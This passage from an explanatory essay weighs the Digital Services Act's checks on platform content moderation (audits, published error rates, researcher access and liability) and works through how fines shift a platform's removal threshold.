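Outsiders also need ways to check whether the company is doing what it promised. The Digital Services Act provides several, and each detects different failures.

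Auditors can examine internal records that other outsiders don't see. According to the CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, the largest platforms must cover their own moderation and recommendation systems in their risk assessments. An auditor could therefore discover that nobody tests the matching software in Ukrainian. But an annual audit is too slow to catch an error that lasts two weeks, and the platform pays for the audit.

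Published error rates let people compare systems and track them over time. Article 15 requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, and article 42 makes the largest platforms break these down by official EU language. This helps speakers of Slovak or Maltese, but it doesn't cover Ukrainian, Arabic or Urdu. The Act also gives companies considerable freedom to choose what they measure, so YouTube could report high accuracy for a system that missed nearly every violation. The figures would be much more useful if platforms had to give precision and recall, with sample sizes, and let outsiders label some of the samples.

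Researcher access lets outsiders ask questions that the company didn't choose. Under article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms to study serious risks in the EU. They might examine whether wrong labels are more common on posts about a war than on posts about football. Such a study may take years, though, and researchers can publish what they find but can't order a correction.

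Liability gives a company a financial reason to act on what the other methods reveal, but it can also distort decisions. Suppose that leaving up a harmful post and wrongly removing a legitimate one each cost a platform 10 units. If it decides without human review, it should remove a post when a violation is more than 50% likely. If the law adds a fine that raises the cost of a miss to 40, the threshold falls to

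10 ÷ (40 + 10) = 20%

so the platform will remove posts that are much more likely to be legitimate than not. Penalties for wrongful removals would push the other way, but a court would then have to decide whether each post was fair, credible or harmful.

Penalties for failing to give reasons, handle an appeal properly or hand over evidence avoid much of this difficulty. The Amsterdam court found that X had broken the law by not explaining its restriction, without having to decide whether Mekić's post was acceptable. A regulator could treat a platform's failure to send disputed content to an outside body in the same way. Such penalties would make it more expensive for a company to prevent anyone from checking its verdicts, though they wouldn't guarantee that the verdicts were correct.
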